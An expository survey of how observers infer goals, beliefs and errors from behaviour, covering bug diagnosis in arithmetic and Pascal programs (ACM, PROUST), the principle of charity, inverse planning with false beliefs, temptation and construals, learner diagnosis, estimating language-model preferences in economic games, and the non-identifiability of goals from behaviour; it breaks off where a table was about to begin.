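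ACM, the program that constructs bugs from simple actions and conditions, refines one set of rules as it works through a pupil's answers. If those rules can't produce the next answer, ACM keeps them as its model of the earlier problems and starts a new model for the rest. Langley and colleagues tested this with ten correct answers followed by ten that a pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug would give. ACM detected the switch and produced two models.

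The test was easy, with a single change and no slips. On real papers, a slip can also produce an answer that the current rules don't allow. ACM tolerates some noise, because it keeps a condition that accounts for most of a pupil's steps even if a few don't fit. But a program that tolerates more noise takes longer to detect a real switch, while one that tolerates less misclassifies slips as switches. Langley and colleagues compare this with what Schlimmer and Granger called concept drift, the problem of telling noisy data from a changing environment, and do not claim to have solved it.

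A rough calculation shows why a single answer is seldom enough to establish that a pupil has switched bugs. Suppose a pupil has followed one bug for ten sums. Before each new sum there is a 2% chance that the pupil switches to one of ten other bugs, all equally likely. The eleventh answer fits one of those ten. The probability of a switch to that bug followed by that answer is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.0019, while the probability of no switch and a slip is 0.98 × 0.005, or 0.0049. A slip is still more than twice as likely. If the twelfth answer fits the same new bug, a switch at the eleventh sum becomes about 70 times as likely as two slips. The program should then reassign the eleventh answer to the new bug. Sums on which the old and new bugs give the same answer don't help locate the switch, so if several of them come just before the first unexpected answer, the program can't determine exactly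 when the switch happened.

Even if ACM divided the paper by VanLehn's pupil at the right places, the resulting models could mislead. There would be one for problems D to G, another for H and I, and a third for the rest, without any indication that all three came from the same gap in the pupil's knowledge. The middle model would be correct subtraction, so a tutor who saw only the first nine problems might conclude that the pupil had just learned to borrow. The two right answers could come from learning or from a repair that happened to work. To find out which, the tutor needs to set more three-column sums that require borrowing in the units column, preferably on another day. A pupil who has learned the method should keep getting them right apart from slips, while one who is still improvising will probably go back to 166 or 266.

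## Diagnosing a mistake when the goal is also unknown

When a pupil subtracts, the worksheet sets the goal, and schools usually teach one method of reaching it. When a student writes a computer program, the assignment sets the overall goal, but the student decides how to divide the task into parts and how to do each part. An observer who sees only the finished program has to guess those decisions before identifying a mistake in it.

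Johnson, Draper and Soloway ran into this problem while planning a tutoring program for beginners in the programming language Pascal (*Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, 1983). To find out which bugs were common, they analysed programs that 204 students had written for their first assignment involving a loop. (Here a bug is a fault in the written program, not a faulty procedure in someone's head.) They couldn't classify the bugs from the code alone, because the number of bugs in a program, and their names, depended on what the researchers thought the student had been trying to write.

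### Two plans for the rainfall problem

In the simplest form of the assignment, students write a program that reads daily rainfall figures and reports their average. The user types 99999 after the last figure, and the program must leave this stop value out of the average. Rainfall can't be negative, so the program should also reject any negative number and prompt the user for another.

There are two common solutions. In the skip-guard plan, the program takes one number at a time. If the number is negative, the program prints an error message; otherwise (ELSE, in Pascal) it adds the number to the total. Either way, it then reads the next number. In the embedded filter loop plan, a small inner loop prints the message and reads again until it gets a number that isn't negative. That number could be 99999, so the program must check for that before adding it to the total.

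Here is a faulty program, in simplified notation:

```
read rain
while rain is not 99999:
    while rain is negative:
        print "Bad input, try again"
        read rain
    add rain to total
    add 1 to days
    read rain
```

The program handles ordinary input correctly. But if the user types 3, 5, −1 and 99999, the inner loop rejects −1, reads 99999 and stops. The program then adds 99999 to the total as if it were a day's rain. When the user types 99999 again to end the program, it gives an average of about 33,336 instead of 4.

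If the student was following the filter plan, the program has one bug, the missing check for 99999. If the student was following the skip-guard plan, it has three. The inner WHILE should be an IF, the READ inside it shouldn't be there, and an ELSE is missing, so the program never skips the addition. Johnson and colleagues had seen beginners make all three kinds of error.

A tutor would give different advice in each case. A student with the filter plan needs to hear that the average is wrong when the stop value comes straight after a negative number. This student may know how to write loops and conditions but have overlooked that the program must handle numbers typed in that order. A student with the skip-guard plan needs an explanation of IF and ELSE. Giving the first student that explanation would teach them nothing new and might lead them to take apart a design that needed only one more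 line.

Johnson and colleagues think the student intended the filter plan. On that interpretation the code has one bug rather than three, which supports their view, but they say this is not their main reason. They recognised the filter plan in the code, and the bug count followed from that.

### When both plans imply two bugs

The count differs because the faulty program begins its inner test with WHILE and reads a new number after the error message. Johnson and colleagues also consider the three programs that result from changing one or both of these details. All four programs add the number without checking it first, which is one bug under either plan.

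| Inner test | Reads again after the message? | Bugs under skip-guard plan | Bugs under filter plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHILE | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| IF | No | 1 | 3 |
| IF | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| WHILE | No | 2 | 2 |

The count is tied in the last two rows, so the observer needs other evidence. The program in the third row uses WHILE correctly for its outer loop. This suggests the student knows what WHILE does and meant to write IF, which favours the skip-guard plan. But the extra READ still fits the filter plan better. For the program in the fourth row, Johnson and colleagues find no help in the rest of the code and do not choose.

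Given a negative number, the fourth program prints the error message forever, because nothing in the inner loop changes the number. Running it would therefore show that there is a bug, but not what the student intended, since many different faults make a program run forever.

### Eight corrections or three

The full assignment also asks for the number of valid days, the number of rainy days and the heaviest rainfall in one day. One student's program had two counters, and Johnson and colleagues worked out two ways to correct it.

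In Pascal, an IF controls only the next statement, unless the programmer groups several statements between BEGIN and END. The student tested whether the number was greater than zero and wrote several statements below the test without grouping them, so the first counter went up on every input, including zeros and negative numbers.

One way to correct the program is to let the first counter count dry days too and use it as the counter of valid days. This takes eight changes, including subtracting one from the counter after each negative number, subtracting the counters where the student had added them, dividing by a different counter to get the average, and swapping the counters in two of the printed messages. Someone who saw this list would conclude that the student had mixed up the two counters.

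The other correction takes three changes. It groups the statements under the first test, so the first counter counts only rainy days. It groups the statements that print the results, so the program prints no average when there is no valid input. It also fixes the test that decides whether to calculate the average. The student's addition, division and messages are then correct as written.

Johnson and colleagues prefer the second correction because it reveals a sensible design. The student had tested for numbers above, equal to and below zero, and had tried to write the appropriate actions for each case. The indentation fits this reading, but they give it little weight because a beginner's layout tends to get worse as the beginner edits the program. A single misunderstanding about how to group statements also explains two of the three bugs.

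Researchers who study programming errors often count the differences between a faulty program and its corrected version. This example shows that such counts can mislead, because another person might have corrected the same program differently. Even when people agree on the correction, it is not obvious what to count. Adding an ELSE to the program in the fourth row of the table also means adding a BEGIN and an END, and Johnson and colleagues could not say whether the missing pieces count as one bug or two.

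### How PROUST searched for plans and bugs together

PROUST diagnosed students' mistakes from their first complete attempt at an assignment. An earlier system, MENO, had compared students' code with a list of typical bugs, without considering how the parts of a program fitted together. Johnson and Soloway write in *PROUST* (1983) that MENO "failed miserably". In *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (1984), they argue that reasoning backwards from a program's faulty behaviour doesn't work when students' programs vary so much and contain so many bugs. PROUST instead tried to reconstruct how the student got from the assignment to the code.

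PROUST starts with a list of the assignment's goals, such as counting the valid days. For each goal, it looks up plans for achieving it, including some that only a beginner would use, and compares each plan with the code. If a plan almost matches, PROUST tries to explain the difference as either a harmless variation or a bug. Whenever an explanation involves a bug, PROUST looks for another interpretation of the code with fewer or less serious bugs. It may also divide a goal differently, so its interpretation of what the student was trying to do can change along with its diagnosis of what went wrong.

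In one example, the student's program adds one to a variable called Valid when the rainfall is zero, and adds one to Rainy when it is positive. At the end, it divides the total by Valid to get the average. PROUST considers two readings:

| | Count all valid days directly | Count dry and rainy days, then add |
|---|---|---|
| What Valid is for | Counting every valid day | Counting dry days |
| What went wrong | The student left out a second line adding one to Valid | The student never added the two counts, and also used Valid as the count of all valid days |
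| Advice | Increase Valid on rainy days too | Use each variable for one purpose, and add the two counts |

PROUST chooses the first reading. It treats the missing line as a slip, perhaps an editing mistake, whereas Johnson and Soloway regard using one variable for two purposes as a sign that the student can barely design a program. The ranking therefore depends on the severity of the bugs as well as their number.

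Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 students' first attempts at the full rainfall problem. It gave complete reports on 137 of them (67%). These programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST correctly recognised 419 (94%). It also reported 32 bugs that weren't there, so about one in fourteen of its bug reports was a false alarm. For the other 69 programs, PROUST rated its own analysis as too uncertain to be useful, and Johnson and Soloway thought giving no advice was better than giving bad advice. The 94% figure therefore applies only to programs that PROUST could interpret.

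A later version of PROUST could also analyse a longer assignment, which asked for a program that processed bank deposits and withdrawals, charged for each withdrawal, and reported the final balance and several totals. The Center for the Study of Evaluation's *Intelligent Computer Assisted Instruction (ICAI)* (1986) notes that PROUST handled one assignment better than the other, but gives only overall figures: about 75% of programs analysed and up to 95% of bugs recognised.

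Johnson and Soloway expected that PROUST would still fail on three kinds of program: those with very rare bugs, those with plans it could not predict, and those that could be clarified only by talking with the student. They recommended sending these students to a human teacher. In *Diagnosing Errors in Statistical Problem-Solving*, Sebrechts and Schooler applied the same approach to statistics with a program called GIDE, which finds errors as it tries to reconstruct a student's solution.

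The Center for the Study of Evaluation found little independent evidence that PROUST inferred students' plans correctly, and its developers acknowledged that, strictly speaking, nobody knew whether it did. This also weakens the 94% figure, because deciding which bugs a program contains requires judging what the student's plan was.

PROUST also did not improve exam results at Yale. Students in a class that could use it averaged 59 on the final exam, compared with 58 in a class that could not. This was a weak test, since PROUST was available for only two of eight homework assignments and about half of each class handed in neither of those two.

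### Fewest mistakes and the principle of charity

A simple rule would be to choose the reading that attributes the fewest mistakes to the student. Bayes' rule shows when this is justified. Among readings that would produce exactly the observed program,

$$P(\text{plan and bugs} \mid \text{program}) \propto P(\text{plan}) \times P(\text{bugs} \mid \text{plan}).$$

If both plans are equally common and each bug occurs independently in about one program in twenty, two extra bugs make a reading about 20 × 20 = 400 times less probable, so an observer should prefer one bug to three. But if the one bug occurs in only one program in a hundred and each of the three occurs in one in four, the three-bug reading is about one and a half times as probable as the one-bug reading (1/64 against 1/100). When the bug counts are equal, as in the last two rows of the earlier table, which reading is more probable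 depends entirely on how common the plans and bugs are.

Several bugs can also share one cause. PROUST's report on one rainfall program has eleven entries, four of them for variables the student never initialized. A student who believed that Pascal starts every variable at zero would make all four omissions. The number of misunderstandings matters more to a tutor than the number of lines to correct.

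PROUST's ranking by seriousness allows for some of this, but a serious mistake can also be common. Using one variable for two purposes may reflect a deep confusion that many people have in their first weeks of programming, and PROUST would then too often mistake the confusion for a slip. *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is* (2015) provides the kind of data that a ranking by frequency would need. Across three institutions, most bugs in students' solutions came from failing to handle invalid or missing input.

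The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker of an unfamiliar language. Which sentences the speaker accepts as true depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to choose meanings that make the speaker right, by the interpreter's own standards, as often as is plausible.

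He gave an everyday example a year later, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A ketch sails past, and your companion calls it a yawl. Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they probably just use the word "yawl" differently from you. The plan behind a program corresponds to the meaning of the word, and a bug corresponds to the false belief.

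However, Davidson's argument does not establish the fewest-mistakes rule. He held that we can't understand someone's words unless we take most of their beliefs to be true. That requires broad agreement, but we can't use it to decide whether a particular program has one bug or three. He also allowed for errors that are easy to explain. Beginners make many of these, and the programs that PROUST could analyse averaged more than three bugs each.

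Sometimes the charitable reading is wrong. Richard Grandy, another philosopher, imagined someone arriving at a party and saying that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in sight with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a real martini in the garden, where the speaker can't see him. The charitable reading is that the remark is about the man in the garden, since that makes it true. But the speaker much more likely meant the man in view and was wrong about him.

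Johnson and Soloway give a programming example with the same structure. A student has to average the numbers that a user types in. The student's program reads only the first number, then repeatedly adds one to it until it reaches 99999, and averages all the numbers along the way. The program would be correct if the goal were to average consecutive whole numbers, but the assignment rules that out. Johnson and Soloway suppose that the student overgeneralised from counters. Adding one to a counter gives the next whole number, so the student may have thought that adding one to an input gives the next input. Someone who applied the fewest-mistakes rule without knowing the assignment would wrongly conclude that the student meant to average consecutive whole numbers and made no mistake.

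Even a player's overall goal in a game may be uncertain. VanLehn describes WEST, a program that coached children in a board game where they made arithmetic expressions from three numbers to decide how far to move. WEST compared the skills in each child's moves with those in an expert's. Sometimes a child used a skill often but also missed many chances to use it. This conflict suggested that something was wrong with WEST's model of the child. Some of these children didn't care about winning and just wanted to bump their opponents as often as possible. WEST therefore reanalysed the whole game under each of a list of other objectives, and adopted one if it reduced the conflict.

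Here a charitable reading was right, since the children were playing well toward goals of their own. But WEST chose from a short list of objectives that children were known to have. With an unlimited list, an observer could make any series of moves look perfect by supposing that the child wanted to make exactly those moves. Formal work on inferring goals and planners together makes this difficulty precise.

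### Asking the programmer

Asking people is the obvious way to find out what they intended. Some studies of professional software development have interviewed programmers to check reports of errors. Johnson and colleagues think an interview would be especially useful for the faulty rainfall program, because it could reveal whether the student had considered that a stop value might follow a negative number. Interviewing 200 students who worked at different terminals was less practical.

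Johnson and colleagues also had doubts about relying on what people say afterwards. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon had argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that researchers can rely on what people say while doing a task, because people are then reporting what is in their short-term memory. Later, people may instead construct a story about what they must have been thinking. Johnson and colleagues found this position a little extreme, but still advised care. A student who has just seen the program count 99999 as rainfall may sincerely say that they had meant to check for it. If an interviewer describes the two plans and asks which one the student had in mind, the student may pick the one that now sounds better.

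An observer can reduce this risk by collecting evidence earlier. Johnson and colleagues saved every valid Pascal version of a program that a student tried to run. If a student's next version adds a check for 99999 and keeps the inner loop, the student was more likely following the filter plan, although they may have changed plans after seeing the program fail. PROUST did not use this evidence, because it analysed each submission independently of the student's earlier work.

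The Center for the Study of Evaluation suggested that PROUST show students the plan it had inferred and let them correct it before giving advice. This would catch some wrong guesses, but beginners may be reluctant to contradict a computer about programming. The evaluators worried, for the same reason, that false alarms could persuade students that correct code was wrong.

*An Inquisitive Code Editor for Addressing Novice Programmers' Misconceptions of Program Behavior* (2021) proposes asking about the code instead. When the editor detects suspicious code, it asks the programmer what the code will do and checks the answer by analysing the program. The question comes while the student is still working, and it has a definite right answer. If a student is asked what the faulty rainfall program does with 99999 after a negative number, and says that it stops without counting the value, the student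 has a false belief about the code. A student who says that it counts the value understands the code, and may not have thought of that case. But a student with either plan could give either answer, so the observer would still have to find out which program the student had meant to write.

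## Inferring what people want when they believe something false

A tutor reading a student's program can tell from the assignment what the student was trying to do, but an observer watching someone choose a restaurant must infer both what the person wanted and what they believed. Inverse planning does this by predicting what a person with each combination of goal and belief would do, then comparing the predictions with what the person did.

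In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) extended the method to people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, instead of treating all their mistakes as noise. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that allows only for noise could predict that this person will smoke again and still be wrong about what they value.

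### From a walk to a preference

In one example, a small map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The short route to the café goes past the second donut store, and a longer route goes past the noodle shop. A diner takes the long route and eats at the café. The noodle shop is closed that day, but the diner may not have known that.

The observer first lists possible combinations of the diner's preferences and beliefs, then calculates how much a diner with each combination would value each trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a favourite restaurant is worth 8 and any other is worth 4. Walking subtracts 1 for the nearer donut store, 2 for the café or the second donut store by the short route, 3 for the noodle shop, and 4 for the café by the long route. A diner who likes the café best values the short route at 8 − 2 = 6 and the long one at 8 − 4 = 4. A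 diner who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open expects to stop there, so values the long route at 8 − 3 = 5.

People don't always take the trip that looks best to them, so the model needs some noise. Evans and colleagues use a standard rule:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\, \mathrm{EU}(a)}$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ is the value the person expects from action $a$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, they choose the best action more often. When $\alpha$ is positive, a mistake that loses more expected value is less likely than one that loses less. The table uses $\alpha = 1$.

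| What the diner wants and believes | Value of nearer donut store | Value of short route | Value of long route | Chance of taking long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the café best | 3 | 6 | 4 | 11% |
| Likes the café best, but expects to give in to donuts on the short route | 3 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Likes noodles best, knows the shop is closed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4% |
| Likes noodles best, thinks the shop is open | 3 | 2 | 5 | 84% |
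| Likes donuts best | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.1% |

Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule. If all five rows were equally likely beforehand, their posterior probabilities are proportional to the values in the last column. The next table compares observers whose models include different rows.

| Mistakes the model allows, besides noise | Likes the café best | Likes noodles best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
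| False beliefs | 11% | 88% |
| Temptation | 96% | 4% |
| Both | 47% | 53% |

From the same walk, one observer is fairly sure that the diner prefers noodles, and another is nearly certain that the diner prefers the café. The observer who allows for both kinds of mistake can't tell which the diner prefers. The observer who allows for neither concludes that the diner prefers the café, but has to treat the route as a detour that such a diner would take only about one time in nine.

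Evans and colleagues' own model has many more than five combinations. It considers a range of values for how much the diner likes each restaurant, how likely they think the noodle shop is to be open, how strongly temptation affects them, and how noisy their choices are. If the diner was confident the shop was open, the walk is most probable when they also like noodles a lot. If they didn't think it was open, the walk is equally probable however much they like noodles, so it provides no evidence about whether they do.

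### Temptation on the way

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of anything $d$ steps in the future by

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. This can reverse a person's preference as they approach something. Suppose that donuts give 6 units of pleasure on arrival, while the café gives 2 on arrival and another 6 one step later. The café is better overall, by 8 to 6. With $k = 1$, a diner ten steps from the donut store, with the café one step beyond it, values the donuts at 6/11 = 0.55 and the café at 2/12 + 6/13 = 0.63, and sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 6 and the café only 2/2 + 6/3 = 3.

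The diner's route depends on whether they predict this change of mind. Evans and colleagues call a diner who correctly predicts it "sophisticated". Such a diner may take the longer route to avoid the donuts, as in the second row of the first table. A naive diner expects to keep preferring the café, so they take the short route and end up eating donuts.

The naive diner's walk looks like a mistake whichever restaurant they prefer. Someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer store, and someone who simply wanted the café would have kept walking. Under the model, the diner either chooses very erratically or is naive. If the diner is naive, they must like the café more than donuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way.

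A person's most frequent choice may therefore not be their favourite. In another example, the same diner makes three trips on slightly different maps, going to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gives a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café. That probability rises if the observer assumes in advance that very erratic choices are less common.

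### Comparing the model with people

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions from the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of a new trip, all taken from a pilot study in which people wrote their own explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. They gave lower ratings to explanations such as wanting variety.

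In the second experiment, the diner might have had false beliefs, and people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. Some of the 31 people who saw the naive walk suggested that the diner didn't know about the nearer donut store or liked the second one better. The 40 who saw the sophisticated walk could suggest that the diner had expected the noodle shop to be open. For both walks, the same three kinds of explanation ranked as most plausible in the model and among people, with false beliefs and preferences above temptation.

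The model ranks temptation lower for a good reason. A naive diner takes that walk only if they like the café a little more than donuts, and most of a naive diner's possible preferences would lead to a different walk. Bayes' rule averages over all these preferences, which lowers the probability of the observed walk. A false belief about the nearer store explains the walk under a wider range of preferences. Temptation explained the walk well in the invented example above because the numbers were already in the narrow range that leads a naive diner to take it.

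In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips with two visits to the donut store, and 54% of them (27 people) inferred that the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Random guessing would also produce a roughly even split, so this is weak evidence that they reasoned as the model does. It is better evidence against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often.

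None of these experiments tested whether the inferences were correct, because no real diner made the walks. The model and the people could share the same wrong idea of how temptation works. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgment.

### Planning with a simplified picture

The diner's false belief concerned one fact, whether a shop was open. People can also misjudge what is possible because they simplify a situation to think about it. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call such a simplified picture a construal. They imagine a woman named Alice who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If Alice thinks of every building as an obstacle, she will go to the fast-food restaurant, and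 an observer who assumes she knows she can walk through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues turned this into a maze with a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks, some of which had pale gaps that a person could walk through. They simulated people who noticed the gaps and people who didn't, each walking through three mazes. In the hardest case, the person preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the gaps. The first maze was the only one where a person could reach the pink goal without using a gap.

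| Preference | Notices the gaps? | First maze | Second maze | Third maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | Pink | Pink | Pink |
| Pink | No | Pink | Yellow | Yellow |
| Yellow | Yes or no | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The simulated person went to pink once and yellow twice, which matches the second row exactly. A standard method that infers only the reward function assumes that everyone notices the gaps, so it considers only the first and third rows. Under that assumption, a preference for yellow leaves one choice unexplained and a preference for pink leaves two, so the method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow. A method that inferred the construal along with the reward function correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the simulated person did notice the gaps, the two methods did about equally well.

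The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% correctly answered pink, while 98% or 99% answered correctly in each of the three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the reward-only method's, but four cases are too few for these correlations to mean much by themselves. The hardest case is more informative because the two methods disagree there, and most people agreed with the joint method. However, the instructions had told people that walkers might overlook the gaps and would always pick their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can account for a possible misunderstanding when told about it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

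Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the construal. Suppose the observer infers a reward function and then acts on it in the real task. Compared with an observer who takes the construal into account, the loss in total reward is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $D$ measures the biggest difference between the real effects of an action and the effects the person pictured, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. In tasks where the distant future matters, even a small simplification could therefore lead to a large loss, although the actual loss may be far below the limit.

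Their method is limited to the construals its designers give it, which in the mazes were noticing the gaps and not noticing them. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. They also list cases where a system would go wrong by assuming that people have full knowledge. It would infer that people who don't apply for financial support don't want the money, when they may not know they are eligible. It would also infer that a driver who starts to merge into another car wants a collision, when the driver may not have seen the car.

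### Diagnosing real learners

Education provides a stronger test of the method because researchers can set the goal and ask learners what they believe. In the 2012 model by Rafferty and colleagues, learners choose the actions that would best reach the goal if their beliefs about those actions were true.

The researchers tested the model with 25 people who learned to fly a simulated spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one particular direction or moved it at random, and people had to find out which did what. Between rounds of experimenting, they planned six flights to given locations and recorded their beliefs about the buttons in drop-down menus. The model inferred these beliefs from the planned button presses, and its most probable hypothesis matched what people said they believed in 73% of flight plans. If someone presses two buttons once each to go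 up and left, the presses don't show which button they think goes up. When plans were ambiguous like this, the model tended to divide its probability about evenly among the explanations that fitted. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, a longer report from 2015, found that the model was about as accurate as human observers in two laboratory experiments.

Rafferty and colleagues also applied the model to a biology game played by 127 students from seven schools. Each student played a microbe and had to buy the right numbers of mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. From the purchases on one level, the model inferred how many of each the student thought was best. These inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later test. Students whose inferred numbers were moderate scored highest, which makes sense because the microbe needs both but wastes resources if it has too many. The result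 shows that the inferred beliefs were related to understanding, but not that the model identified each student's belief correctly, because nobody asked the students what numbers they had in mind.

A game can also provide poor evidence if players with different beliefs would make the same moves. The dissertation *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design* extends the idea of choosing informative questions to the design of games. It describes a way to predict how much a game will reveal about players' beliefs before anyone plays it. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as a design made without such predictions.

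In algebra, the learner's actions are the steps of a solution. In *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, Rafferty and Griffiths (2014) let people write any steps they liked and described each person with six numbers. Three are the chances of following particular mal-rules, such as moving a term across the equals sign without changing its sign. The fourth shows whether the person combines unlike terms, such as $2x$ and 3. The last two are the chance of an arithmetic error and a measure of how efficiently the person chooses steps.

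Someone who goes from $2x + 3 = 6$ to $2x = 9$ may have moved the 3 without changing its sign, or moved it correctly and then miscalculated 6 − 3. The model assigns a higher probability to the sign error if the person makes similar mistakes with other terms but rarely gets ordinary calculations wrong. Earlier research had found that pupils follow mal-rules (incorrect rules) inconsistently, so the model estimates how often a person follows each rule rather than whether they have it.

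Rafferty and Griffiths, in *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving*, describe the prior they used for these chances, which favours low error rates and has an average of 25%. If someone changes the sign correctly ten times in a row, the estimated chance of a sign error falls to 1 in 14, or 7%. If they get it wrong in three out of five moves, the estimate rises to 4 in 9, or 44%. Someone who never has to multiply out a bracket keeps an estimate of 25% for that error, which says nothing about them in particular. (These figures assume that the observer can tell which error occurred at each step.)

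With simulated learners, whose true values the researchers knew, the median error was below 0.1 for five of the six numbers and below 0.25 for the efficiency measure, which has a wider range. With real people, the model found an interpretation, though not necessarily the correct one, for more than 98% of steps. On a sample of steps, its interpretations generally agreed with those of human observers. The rate of arithmetic errors it inferred was also related to people's scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet. In a comparison with 40 adults, most of the model's diagnoses were about as certain when people could write any steps as when a program made them correct each mistake before continuing.

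Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths point out in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* that the model assumes people learn nothing during the assessment. If someone makes sign errors on the first ten problems and none on the next ten, the model estimates a moderate rate of sign errors throughout. The researchers also warn that the model may fit some people's behaviour poorly. They later built a similar model for fraction arithmetic, described in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*.

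Inverse planning also takes a lot of computation as tasks grow, because the observer has to solve the planning problem again for every hypothesis. Evans and colleagues could check every combination on their small map. Algebra has infinitely many possible equations, so Rafferty and Griffiths grouped similar ones together. In *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks*, Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tried to infer what players knew from their movements in the computer game Minecraft. The number of paths grew exponentially, and they also relied on a simplified version of the world.

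### Estimating preferences and flaws in language models

Researchers can tell a language model in words what to want, then test whether those instructions can be inferred from its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 personas, 23 of which had definite targets for how much the model should care about money, inequality and the environment, and how it should divide its concern for money between itself and its partner.

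Each language model played three games with a scripted partner. In the first, players could pay into a shared fund. In the second, they had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. Abels and colleagues used the choices to estimate each model's preferences together with five features of its decision-making: how reliably it picks options it values more, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random.

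The estimated preferences broadly matched the personas, with a correlation between targets and estimates of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The method clearly distinguished extreme personas. Within the concern for money, the estimated concern for the partner (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.05 for personas told to care only about their own money and 0.93 for those told to care only about the partner's. The method was worse at finer differences. Personas with target weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. For the persona told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource.

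A gap between the intended preferences and the estimated ones could mean that the method failed or that the language model didn't follow its instructions. To test which was more likely, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the estimation. The estimated preferences gave better predictions than the intended ones, even when the researchers re-estimated the decision-making features to suit the intended ones, so at least part of the gap reflects how the models behaved. Predictions were also worse when the researchers estimated preferences but assumed that decisions were nearly perfect.

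Preferences and flaws can still explain the same choice. A model that contributes little to the shared fund may put little weight on its partner's payoff, fail to plan ahead, or discount future benefits. Abels and colleagues report that a higher estimate for one of these factors can make up for a lower estimate for another.

Doubling all the preference weights and halving the reliability of choice leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The researchers avoid this ambiguity by adopting the convention that the weights sum to one. Similarly, a model that gives the future no weight makes the same choices as one that never looks beyond the current round. Which of these explanations is inferred depends on the priors, which here favour far-sighted, reliable choice unless the evidence points elsewhere. Abels and colleagues accept that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly does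 not uniquely separate them.

They also simplified the problem by telling each language model exactly how its partner would behave and assuming that the model believed them. If a model held back its own money because it expected a generous partner to turn selfish, the method could not attribute that choice to a false belief, and its results could wrongly suggest that the model lacked concern for others.

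## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Suppose someone will pay up to $5 for a ticket that might win a prize. If they are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, the most they will pay is their estimate of the chance of winning multiplied by what the prize is worth to them. A 50% chance of a prize worth $10 gives $5, as does a 25% chance of a prize worth $20 or any other pair with the same product. If the true chance is 25%, we can't tell from the price alone whether the person overestimates the chance and values the prize at $10, or estimates it correctly and values the prize at $20.

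Selling the person more tickets of the same kind won't show whether they overestimate the chance of winning or value the prize more highly, but telling them that the true chance is 25% might. Someone who had believed it was 50% and values the prize at 10 will now pay only 2.50, while someone who already believed it was 25% and values the prize at 20 will still pay 5.

The test relies on the person accepting what they hear. Someone who values the prize at 10 and still believes the chance is 50% will also still pay 5. A new top price of 3.75 is ambiguous too. The person might value the prize at 10 and have moved only halfway, from 50% to 37.5%. Or they might value it at 15, have thought the chance was one in three, and have accepted the correction completely. An observer can't choose between these explanations from the prices alone, without assuming something about how people respond to information.

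### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result. They imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, including what the person would pay after hearing any statement about the odds, and who wants to split it into a planner and a reward function. They show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A person with this planner acts from pure habit, so their actions are compatible with wanting anything.

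Each row below gives an alternative explanation of the pupil who never resets the carry, and each explanation predicts every answer this pupil would write, including 1345 for 328 + 917.

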